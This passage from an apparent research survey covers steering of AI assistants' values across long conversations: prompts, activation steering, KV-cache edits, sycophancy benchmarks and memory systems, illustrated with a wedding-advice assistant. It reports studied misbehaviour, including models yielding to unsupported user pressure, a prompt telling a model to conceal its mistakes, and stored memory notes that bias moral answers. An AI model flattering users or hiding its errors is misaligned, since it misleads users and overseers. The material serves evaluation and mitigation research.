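Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. A user who pushed toward one value generally moved the assistant toward it. This reversed the average preference for universalism over power, but not the stronger preference for self-direction over security.

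The assistant's steering opposed the user in 48 combinations of two trade-offs, three models, four methods and two directions. In 39 of them, the average score ended up on the side of the default leaning. It made little difference whether the assistant's steering or the user pushed that way.

The steering may still have had an effect. Suppose an unsteered model scores +0.5, and the steering and the user can each move the score by 0.8. If they push in opposite directions, they cancel out and the score stays at +0.5, on the default's side, whichever value the steering promotes. If the assistant already leans toward independence, the bride has this advantage, and the company's instruction has to outweigh both her objections and the default.

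To isolate the effect of the instruction, a tester can subtract the conversation in which only the user pushes. In the Qwen3 example, the published net drift was −1.96 with the system prompt and −1.18 with the user alone. The effect of the instruction therefore shrank by 0.78, and the rest of the fall would have happened anyway. The same subtraction for all three models, using the averages that Liscio and colleagues report for system prompts, gives these changes in the instruction's effect between turns one and ten:

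| Model | Toward self-direction, user opposes | Toward self-direction, user agrees | Toward security, user opposes | Toward security, user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.85 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.20 | +0.15 | −1.12 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.86 |

The instruction usually lost much of its effect, about as much when the user agreed with it as when the user opposed it. An opposing user shifted the advice toward the opposite value but did not make the instruction's effect fade faster. The results for universalism and power are less regular, but the instruction lost less under opposition in five of six comparisons. This may be because an agreeing user already brings out the value, so the instruction adds less. Small differences could be chance, since each average covers only five scenarios.

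The direction of steering mattered more, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of steering it toward self-direction lasted, but the effect of steering it toward security fell by more than a point. A company that tested only an instruction to favour independence might wrongly conclude that an instruction to favour tradition would last equally well.

### Prompts drifted and activation steering broke down

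With both prompt methods, the replies stayed fluent but the values drifted back toward the default. For example, a system prompt steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power, but by turn seven its average score had crossed back to universalism, even though the user agreed. Adaptive reminders kept the score on the power side in that case, but they did no better overall than the fixed prompt in the trade-off between self-direction and security.

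Activation steering reverted less when the target went against the default, but in some directions the replies degenerated into repetition. A judge model rated their coherence from 0 to 100. These are the averages for contrastive activation addition with an opposing user:

| Steered toward | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 86.0 | 89.8 | 93.1 |
| Security | 21.5 | 28.4 | 77.8 |
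| Universalism | 82.1 | 23.1 | 63.0 |
| Power | 54.7 | 88.4 | 86.8 |

Without steering, Qwen3 scored about 84 and the Llama models about 93. The Llama models broke down even when steered toward universalism, which they already favoured, so steering against the default can't be the only cause of the breakdown. Stronger steering didn't reliably help. For Llama 3.1 8B steered toward security with an agreeing user, raising α from 4 to 5 cut coherence from 28.5 to 11.6 but barely changed the average alignment. The soft version delayed the breakdown but didn't prevent it.

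A probe can completely miss that a reply has broken down into repetition. In one conversation about leaving a stable job, Llama 3.1 70B was supposed to favour security, but by turn five it kept repeating "lack of". The probe gave this reply +0.87, an ordinary score for a reply that favours self-direction. Repetition can also look like stability, because near-identical text gets near-identical scores. A tester should therefore check that replies make sense before interpreting their value scores. Users would notice the repetition at once, but they could easily miss a change in values if the replies stayed fluent.

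All these conversations were in English, and one model played every user. Real people may be more persuasive, less consistent or more willing to change the subject. The probe was only moderately accurate, and it was least accurate for power. The score is also a difference between two values, so a fall could mean a reply gave less weight to self-direction, more weight to security, or both.

### Hearing the other side before or after answering

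In the contests above, the assistant always answered a fixed opening question before the user began to push. This order can matter a great deal. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The researchers chose posts that had divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models debated for up to four rounds, stopping earlier if they agreed.

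In parallel debates, each model gave its first verdict before seeing any other model's. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28 to 41% for the other two models. In sequential debates, later speakers saw the verdicts already given in the same round, and GPT-4.1 tended strongly to agree with them. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

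A statistical model separated inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, from conformity to other speakers. It also allowed for each model's usual verdicts and for differences between the dilemmas. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round | Each matching verdict in previous rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
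| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | 1.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | 0.99 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict with probability 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. One matching verdict earlier in the round multiplies those odds by 9.20, raising the probability to about 80%. For Claude, the probability would rise from 30% to only about 31%.

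The wedding assistant might therefore keep recommending the long ceremony if it does so before the bride objects, but agree with her at once if her first message says she wants a short one. A company should test both orders, because a test in which the assistant always answers first could overstate how well the steering resists her preference.

In the debates, changes of verdict also came with changes in expressed values. When models started out disagreeing and later reached a consensus, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% when they failed to agree. Instructing models to emphasise empathy increased their references to it by 20 to 40% but left the course of the debates largely unchanged. A steering instruction can therefore change the values a model cites without much changing how readily it gives way.

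These models are now old, and the speakers were other models, not users. The speakers also explained their verdicts, so a model that changed its answer may have been responding to a good argument.

### Disagreement without reasons

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users regardless of the evidence, often tests models with a user who disagrees but gives no argument. For the benchmark SYCON-Bench, described in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models a side on each of 100 debate topics. The user then sent the same unexplained disagreement four times. The benchmark measures how many turns a model keeps its side (turn of flip) and how often it switches (number of flips).

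Qwen2.5 7B kept its assigned side for an average of 0.83 turns and switched 2.63 times, while the 72B version kept it for 4.90 turns and switched 0.02 times. An average below one turn means the smaller model sometimes failed to take the assigned side even in its first reply, before anyone had disagreed. Part of its poor score therefore reflects a failure to adopt the side rather than a failure to keep it. The wording of the prompt also affected how long Qwen2.5 7B kept its side, which was 1.10 turns when it was told to think independently and 4.02 when it was described as a person called Andrew.

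The benchmark counts a neutral reply as a flip, which makes sense in a debate. But if the wedding assistant answered an objection by setting out both sides, many people would consider that good advice.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. A model first answered a question, and the user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The models ended up accepting 1.3% of false claims about easily checked facts, but they endorsed the user's personal choice in 77% of conversations. That rate ranged from 39% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

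The style of the pressure made little difference. Simply repeating the position succeeded in 15.0% of conversations overall, compared with 12.9% when the user added a logical fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal. Models usually yielded early. Of the positions they endorsed at the end, they had first endorsed 84% right after the first push. A plain objection in a short conversation can therefore reveal much of a model's tendency to yield, though not the slower drift that appears over fifty turns. The models had no system prompt, so these rates don't show how well a model instructed to favour tradition would resist the same pressure.

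### When yielding is the right response

The 77% isn't a failure rate, because a person who has decided how to live may want help acting on that decision, and an assistant that kept arguing would be overbearing. Even for an assistant steered toward tradition, the right response depends on what the bride's message changes.

| The bride's message | What it changes | A reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|
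| She repeats that it is her own day | Nothing | Acknowledge her frustration and keep giving weight to the custom |
| Her grandmother can't sit through a two-hour ceremony | The facts | Suggest a shorter rite that her grandmother can attend |
| She has decided on a short ceremony | The decision | Help her plan it, and suggest customs that would fit |
| She asks the assistant to stop considering tradition | Perhaps the target value | Comply if the company lets users change the target |

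The assistant can change its recommendation in response to the second and third messages without changing the value behind it. A short ceremony chosen so that the grandmother can attend still respects family custom. The hardest messages challenge the value itself. If the bride explains that the long ceremony only became usual in her grandparents' generation, she gives a reason to doubt that tradition requires it. The assistant should take this seriously, but it could still point out that the ceremony matters to her grandparents.

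The users in the experiments of Liscio and colleagues also gave reasons. In the conversation that ended in repetition, the user had mentioned having savings and a supportive partner. Both make leaving a stable job safer, so even advice based only on security should have become more favourable to leaving. The probe might have registered that change as drift toward self-direction. These reasons can't explain all of the fading, however, because the instruction to favour security lost just as much of its effect when the user also argued for security.

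Trying to stop a model from ever yielding to users can do harm. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy comes from a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answers using information from the conversation. The model errs by giving a user's assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. The researchers found that the internal components behind deference to users also matter for useful updating, so reducing deference may also weaken that updating.

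In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in four small open models. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure made it abandon them 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often when given evidence. The trade-off didn't appear on every dataset, and training for both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence reduced it.

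Stricter prompts can cause a different problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) told eight recent models to put accuracy first. On average, the models then gave in to pressure in 5% of the sycophancy scenarios, down from 33%, but they also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test for this, up from 5.5%. A company that makes its instruction about tradition stricter should check whether the assistant still responds properly to the bride's distress.

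### Separating reasons from insistence

Ma and colleagues use two rates to distinguish yielding from legitimate updating:

Yielding = correct answers abandoned under unsupported pressure / answers correct at the start

Updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers wrong at the start

Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B had a yielding rate of 70.5% and an updating rate of 60.7%, averaged over four datasets. A good model would have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. When the researchers presented the same evidence as the user's own claim, the updating rate fell to 53.9%. This third condition is useful because it changes the source of the evidence but not its content.

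These formulas need a correct answer, which a choice between tradition and independence doesn't have. Using a moral benchmark's labels as the correct answers creates new problems. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without saying why. They divided the rate at which models changed wrong answers to correct ones by the rate at which they changed correct answers to wrong ones. The ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, which suggests that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. However, the models' initial moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing between two options would. If the labels are unrelated to the models' own judgements, we would expect a ratio near 1.

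For values, it makes more sense to vary the quality of the user's reason. A tester can copy the wedding conversation at turn twenty, add a different message to each copy, and then ask the same question about the ceremony. The scores below are invented:

| Added message | Support for the long ceremony | Weight given to tradition |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral remark | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| An objection | 4.0 | 4.2 |
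| The same objection with an irrelevant fact | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| The same objection with a relevant fact | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Here the objection alone lowers support for the long ceremony by 1 point. The fact about the grandmother's health lowers it by a further 2.9 points compared with an irrelevant fact of the same length. The weight given to tradition hardly changes between those two messages, so the assistant used the new fact to revise its advice while keeping its target value. If that weight had also dropped to 1, the assistant would have treated a practical problem as a reason to abandon tradition.

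Every objection should name the same alternative. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user saying the model was wrong from the effect of the answer the user proposed, and found that for short factual answers the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. An objection that mentions a short ceremony might likewise have more effect than one that only says the advice is wrong, regardless of the reason the user gives.

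The company should also vary the source of the fact about the grandmother. It could come from the bride in one copy and from the wedding planner in another. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) did something similar in an experiment on moral dilemmas, attributing the same kind of planted position to the model itself, the user or another AI. The company should reverse the whole test too, with an assistant steered toward independence and a bride who wants the long ceremony.

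Someone also has to decide how much each reason should change the advice. For questions of probability, *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. It found that social pressure can accidentally move an overly stubborn model closer to the right answer, so a better final answer doesn't prove that the model weighed the evidence well. Wedding advice has no equivalent rule, so people who know the customs could decide before the test which facts matter and what range of advice would be reasonable given each one.

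The reasons should also range from weak to strong. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, every model updated whenever the evidence called for it. Current models may be good at this, or the evidence may have been too obvious to reveal a weakness.

Finally, the bride's request to stop considering tradition needs a separate test, because it depends on whether she has the authority to change the target value, not on her reasons. The company can run the conversation with one system prompt that lets users change that value and another that doesn't. The advice should change after her request only under the first prompt.

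## Steering a model's internal activations over many turns

Activation steering is applied again at every token, but when assistants steered this way talked with users who preferred the opposite value, their replies often broke down into repetition, more so in some steering directions than in others. For these conversations, Liscio and colleagues chose one steering strength per model from a small sweep, so a more careful search might have avoided some of the breakdown. Experiments on other concepts have varied the steering method and measured its effects over many turns.

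### How edits build up in the stored context

Attention works by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The better they match, the more information the model takes from that token's value vector (a technical term that has nothing to do with human values). Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, give the usual formula:

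Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and value vectors, and D is the length of each key. Softmax turns the matches into the attention weights. The model stores the keys and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them.

If the system adds a steering vector at layer 20, the later layers compute their keys and values from the altered activations, and these go into the cache. The system also adds the vector when it processes the next token, which attends to the altered cache entries from earlier tokens. Belitsky and colleagues argue that small changes can compound this way until the text degrades.

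A toy model shows how steering could build up over a conversation. Suppose a steering vector shifts each token's activations by 1 unit, and each token also picks up a fixed fraction of the average shift among earlier tokens. If the fraction is 0.5, each token's total shift levels off at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If it is 0.9, the shift levels off at 10. A steering strength that works well in the first reply could therefore be far too high by the tenth.

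Steered replies also stay in the conversation as text, and the model may imitate them. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the finished conversation through the model again without the vector, which rebuilds the cache from the same words. If the next reply is just as repetitive, the text is probably the cause.

Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated edits by changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt:

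K* = K + cₖSₖ  and  V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

Here Sₖ and Sᵥ are steering vectors for the key and value vectors, and cₖ and cᵥ set their strength. The method was used to make small models reason step by step within a single answer. Over fifty turns, an edit made once near the start might lose influence, as a system prompt does.

### Steering fewer tokens

A simple way to limit the build-up is to skip some tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p:

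h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic text that it showed when they steered every token. Steering toward fear or sadness needed more tokens, with p = 0.7 keeping over 75% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition rose with the share of steered tokens, and so did perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text looks to another language model. The best strength α was higher when fewer tokens were steered, so the two settings have to be tuned together. These were all single outputs.

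Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered far fewer tokens over much longer text. The aim was to stop reasoning models from repeatedly doubting their own solutions to mathematics problems. The system added a vector only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3 to 5% of tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

N has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the current activations, so with α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activations. In a test of Qwen3 1.7B on 120 questions without steering, 39 to 47% of paragraphs after the fifth began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". With steering, at most 0.5% did at any position up to the 50th paragraph. Adding a random vector of the same length made little difference.

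Vitenko also tested the cache directly on 789 steered answers totaling 1.93 million tokens. The model processed the same text of each answer with and without the edits. For tokens right after an edit, the median probability was 793 times higher with the edit. For the other tokens, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than about 20%. The stored edits therefore had very little effect on later tokens, and the steering lasted because the system renewed it at every paragraph.

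This may work less well for values, because respect for tradition should shape a whole paragraph, while the decision to start one with a doubt concerns only the next few words. The test also covered only single answers with no user, and steering shortened the answers, so fewer reached the later positions. The doubt count included only English words, although the steered model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard competition problems. Steering can also be too strong even when it edits few tokens. With α = 2, a much larger Qwen3 model ran to the token limit in 39% of its answers to those problems.

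### Removing irrelevant content from the vector

A steering vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, including accidental ones. If the company's examples of respect for tradition all mention weddings, the vector will push the assistant toward weddings as well, at every token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out such content by comparing the target with many other concepts:

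A = S_target − (r/n) Σ S_c

v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

Here μ_target is the average activation for texts about the target concept, and μ_all is the average over all concepts. Each S is a table of how far a concept's texts lie from μ_all in every direction. The sum covers the n other concepts, and r sets their weight. P keeps the few directions that score highest in A and removes the rest. For example, if the plain difference were (3, 4), with 3 for tradition and 4 for weddings, an ideal filter would leave (3, 0).

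To test the filter, the researchers took about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from a single topic. Steering scores fell by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

They then ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, steering it toward five general concepts, such as islands, mathematical operations and negative criticism of art. The user's follow-up questions were the same for every method, and a judge model rated whether each reply expressed the concept and was reasonably fluent. The table gives averages for the first three and last three turns.

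| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The system prompt lost some of its effect, but the replies stayed fluent. With contrastive activation addition, the plain method, replies expressed the concept as often at the end as at the start, but by the end most had collapsed into repetition. Fluency and concept expression have to be rated on the same reply, because a model that alternated between fluent, off-concept replies and repetitive, on-concept ones could score 50% on each without producing any reply that was both fluent and on-concept.

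The advantage over plain addition is large, but the 9-point lead over the system prompt could be chance, since each percentage covers only 90 replies from 30 conversations. The fluency standard was also low, since a passing reply could contain noticeable errors. In a separate study of single replies, the judge's fluency ratings correlated at only 0.19 with people's, partly because people gave most replies the top score. The judge and the people still ranked the steering methods in the same order.

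### Steering only when the activations fall short

Plain addition keeps pushing even when the activations already express the target. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared it with two methods that first measure the position ρ of each token along the steering direction. If ρ is above a threshold m, both leave the token alone. Otherwise they apply one of these edits:

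Target projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Here v has length 1 and s is a fixed target position. Target projection moves every low token to s, while mirror projection moves a token further the lower it starts. With m = 5, s = 8 and α = 1, the three methods would have these effects:

| Position before | Add 3 to every token | Target projection | Mirror projection |
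|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The threshold should limit the build-up, because the system stops adding to later tokens if earlier edits have already moved them past m. Activation capping, which keeps a model near its usual assistant character, works similarly.

The multi-turn tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. In 20 scenarios of 5 turns each, a system prompt told the model to conceal its mistakes while steering pushed it toward honesty. In 40 conversations of 10 turns each, the prompt told it to dismiss people's feelings while steering pushed it toward compassion. All three methods restored the target trait and maintained it throughout. In the compassion test, coherence declined under plain addition but stayed steady under the other two methods.

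Herbster and colleagues measured repetition between turns in two ways. Sentence reuse is the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn. Four-gram repetition is the share of a reply's distinct four-word sequences that also appear in earlier replies. Plain addition produced the most repetition on both measures, and mirror projection produced the least.

Both measures rise even without steering, because there is more and more earlier text to match. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) shows that unsteered text can degrade badly. When a model continued long stories from its own output, a judge marked 50% of passages as degenerate without steering, 65% with constant steering and 58% with adaptive steering.

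A badly placed threshold can also make the model worse at unrelated tasks. On Llama, activations for ordinary text often lay near or below the honesty threshold, so target projection edited them even when the text had nothing to do with honesty, and the model did worse on general tests. Similarly, a badly placed threshold for tradition might alter the assistant's reply when the bride asks for a spreadsheet formula.

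### Training the steering on longer conversations

Activation steering can also fade while the text stays fluent. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter, an add-on network that edits the activations of an otherwise unchanged model. The adapter learns to imitate a prompt at adjustable strength:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α

Here π_base gives the probabilities of the next token without the instruction, and π_prompted gives them with it. Setting α = 1 gives the same result as prompting, and values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's effect. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "temple" from 0.2 to 0.4. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, α = 2 raises it to 0.64.

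At each token, the adapter calculates a direction u and a threshold τ from the instruction and the 16 most recent edited states. It then applies the edit

h′ = h + max(τ − u·h, 0)u

and adjusts the length of the result. Like the projection methods, it leaves a token alone if the activations are already past the threshold.

The ten-turn test covered 100 general concepts on Gemma 2 9B. The adapter scored 1.55 out of 2 for expressing the concept at turn 1, 1.13 at turn 2 and 0.69 at turn 10. The score for a prompt given only in the first message fell from 1.44 to 0.20, about the same as with no steering. Over turns 2 to 10, the adapter scored 0.65 lower than it did on the same requests given separately, so harder requests in later turns can't explain its decline.

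The original adapter was trained only on single replies. A second version was trained with one to four unrelated turns before half the requests. Its overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten turns, while the original's fell to 0.75 by turn 10. Training took three times as long, but the method was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that unfamiliar long contexts caused much of the fading. A company could likewise take its contrasting examples from the middle of conversations instead of from standalone texts.

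Repeating the prompt in every user message was nearly as effective, scoring 1.34 overall at turn 10, or 1.47 when combined with the original adapter. Longer training may not be worth the cost for a company that can already repeat its instruction.

A model can also counteract steering while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B away from the question it was answering. In 3.8% of cases, the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic. Smaller models did this less often. Advice that favours tradition is rarely as out of place as an off-topic answer, so it may not trigger the same response.

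### What determines whether steering lasts

The best evidence concerns the vector's direction and the data used to train the steering. Xenos and colleagues applied the filtered and plain vectors in the same way and tuned the strength of each, so the difference between 80% and 10% good replies comes mainly from direction. In the ten-turn test of the adapter, adding earlier turns to the training data largely prevented the fading.

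Strength and frequency are harder to separate, since raising either one increases the total amount of steering. Eshraghi and colleagues held strength fixed and found, in single outputs, that steering more tokens made the text worse. Vitenko's steering kept working at high strength with very few edits, but the experiment didn't compare this with steering every token. Lowering the strength during a reply, as in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), can reduce repetition. When steering toward a value, though, this might keep the text from breaking down but let the value fade.

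### From general concepts to values

The cache works the same way whatever a vector represents, so edits for tradition could build up just as edits for islands do. The success rates are less likely to carry over to tradition, because a reply can pass a test for islands by mentioning one, even where it doesn't belong, while advice that respects tradition has to weigh the custom against the bride's other concerns.

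Honesty and compassion are closer to the values being studied, but developers already train models toward both. Steering toward them therefore restores a default that the system prompt had suppressed, while a company that steers toward tradition may be pushing against the default. The tests of general concepts also don't compare steering toward two opposing targets, so they couldn't have detected the breakdown that Liscio and colleagues found when steering values in one direction but not the other.

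The filter could also remove a value's own direction when related values overlap with it. If the ten Schwartz values were evenly spaced around a flat circle, the other nine would have on average 4/9 as much scatter along the tradition direction as tradition itself, mostly because of tradition's neighbours and opposites. With r above 2.25, the filter would treat that direction as a distraction and might remove it. Xenos and colleagues tried values of r up to 100 in one test. The filter worked well for emotions and personality traits, which also overlap, so the problem may be avoidable. *VIAS* (2026) takes a different approach to overlapping values and studies how the choice of response pairs affects the vectors. Before trying a filtered vector in long conversations, the company should check that the first replies still favour tradition, and that the filter hasn't left only the features that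 distinguish tradition from conformity.

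## Accumulated text and stored memory over extended use

Text other than a user's arguments can also change the values a model expresses. If the bride asks for a summary of a long book about modern weddings, the book may still be in the context when she asks about the vows. The application may also save notes about her and supply them in later sessions. Either the book or the notes can change the model's advice even if nobody argues against tradition.

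### Text that builds up in one context

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again with the work still in the context. They compared four tasks. In a debate, two models that had started with opposite views argued. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a single technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In reading, a model summarised up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure. In research, a model looked up such works on the web and wrote a report.

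The questions for debate and persuasion were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests, and those for reading and research covered 51 political topics, such as gun control. The researchers recorded which side a model chose when asked and which side its actions supported. To test actions, they either described a situation and asked what the model would do, or gave it tools and a task. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

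| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
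| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Debate changed more than half of GPT-5's stated answers. Reading had a smaller effect, with the largest change, 27.2%, in Grok 4. Research changed stated answers less than reading did in all six models. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text enters the context.

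When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced a persuader for two to ten rounds, their stated answers changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. A tester who asked the wedding assistant for its opinion after a few turns could therefore miss a later change in what it books.

The action scores may not always reflect a model's values, though. In one task, a model working at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant with missing documents, and the judge model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. The first model may just have been following the checkpoint's rules.

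### How much would change if the tester simply asked twice?

The percentages in the table are raw differences between the first answer and the second. They include any answers that would have changed anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. If a model picks one of two options with probability p each time, two independent answers will differ with probability

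2p(1 − p)

This is 9.5% for p = 0.95 and 18% for p = 0.9, so chance alone could account for most of the changes after research. It can't account for GPT-5's 54.7%, because the formula never exceeds 50%, even for a model that answers at random. Chance might also account for the smaller debate figures, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the two models disagreed, and models probably answer such borderline questions less consistently than usual.

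*AMEL* (2026) measures this noise by putting each item to a model ten times with no history. In a pilot, 95.9% of answers matched the majority answer for their item, which implies that two answers to the same item would differ at most about 8% of the time. The experiment also tests whether a history of mostly negative verdicts makes the model more likely to give another. Any such effect has to exceed the noise. The bias the paper found did not grow as the history lengthened from 5 to 50 turns.

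As another control, Ding and colleagues asked five questions with fixed answers, such as the product of 7 and 8 or the capital of France, after the long coding sessions that changed models' manner. For 21 of 22 models, the judge's scores on these questions were the same after the coding session as after filler text, so the changes in manner weren't just the judge's reaction to a long context.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number, since random changes in both directions tend to cancel out. The models' stated views generally moved toward the politics of the text they read, and this shift didn't seem to depend on particular arguments. On a smaller set of questions, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, both with the full text and after the researchers hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. The general outlook of a book about modern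 weddings might likewise influence the assistant even if the book never mentions vows.

None of these models had a target value to maintain, so the experiment shows how far the baseline can move but not whether an instruction to favour tradition would have kept its effect.

### How a stored note gets back into the prompt

Closing the conversation removes the book from the context, but notes about the user can return. A memory system first has a model extract short notes from a conversation. It stores them and later inserts some or all of them into a new prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as

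p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of notes about the user, q is the new question, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. Many assistants put the whole set into the system prompt. Others convert the question and the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and insert only the notes closest to the question.

Either way, the user's words can gain authority. Suppose the bride writes, after a bad phone call, that her family is pressuring her, and the assistant replies that her grandparents may just be worried. The system saves "User dislikes family pressure". A week later, this note appears in the system prompt next to the company's instruction to respect tradition. The note omits the phone call and the assistant's reply, so the model has no way to distinguish a passing mood from a settled value.

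### Notes compared with the full conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether this loss of context matters. They generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a norm that could justify an immoral action. The model then answered a related question with the full conversation in its context, with notes from one of three commercial memory systems, or with neither. The score is the share of initially correct answers that switched to the answer favoured by the user's belief. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

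| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 notes and 47 tokens, yet it had about seven times the effect of the full conversation. The length of the added text can't explain this difference. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. In a further test, Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's norm (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). But if the user accepted the correction before the system extracted its notes, the rate fell to 6.9%.

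The moral questions came from stories where people strongly agreed about the right action, so switching away from it was clearly an error, unlike changing the wedding advice. But the notes were effective at steering the models toward right answers as well as wrong ones. When the user's stored view was correct, the memory systems fixed 72 to 87% of the moral answers that had been wrong at first.

### Notes from two weeks of real use

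Those conversations were all synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real ones for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on about ten days.

The researchers then gave five models each student's conversations, or a memory profile extracted from them, and asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

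Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its replies. The students' conversations raised this by 12 percentage points and the memory profiles by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points, and for GPT-4.1 Mini, 4 and 16. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the conversations but did not change significantly with the profiles.

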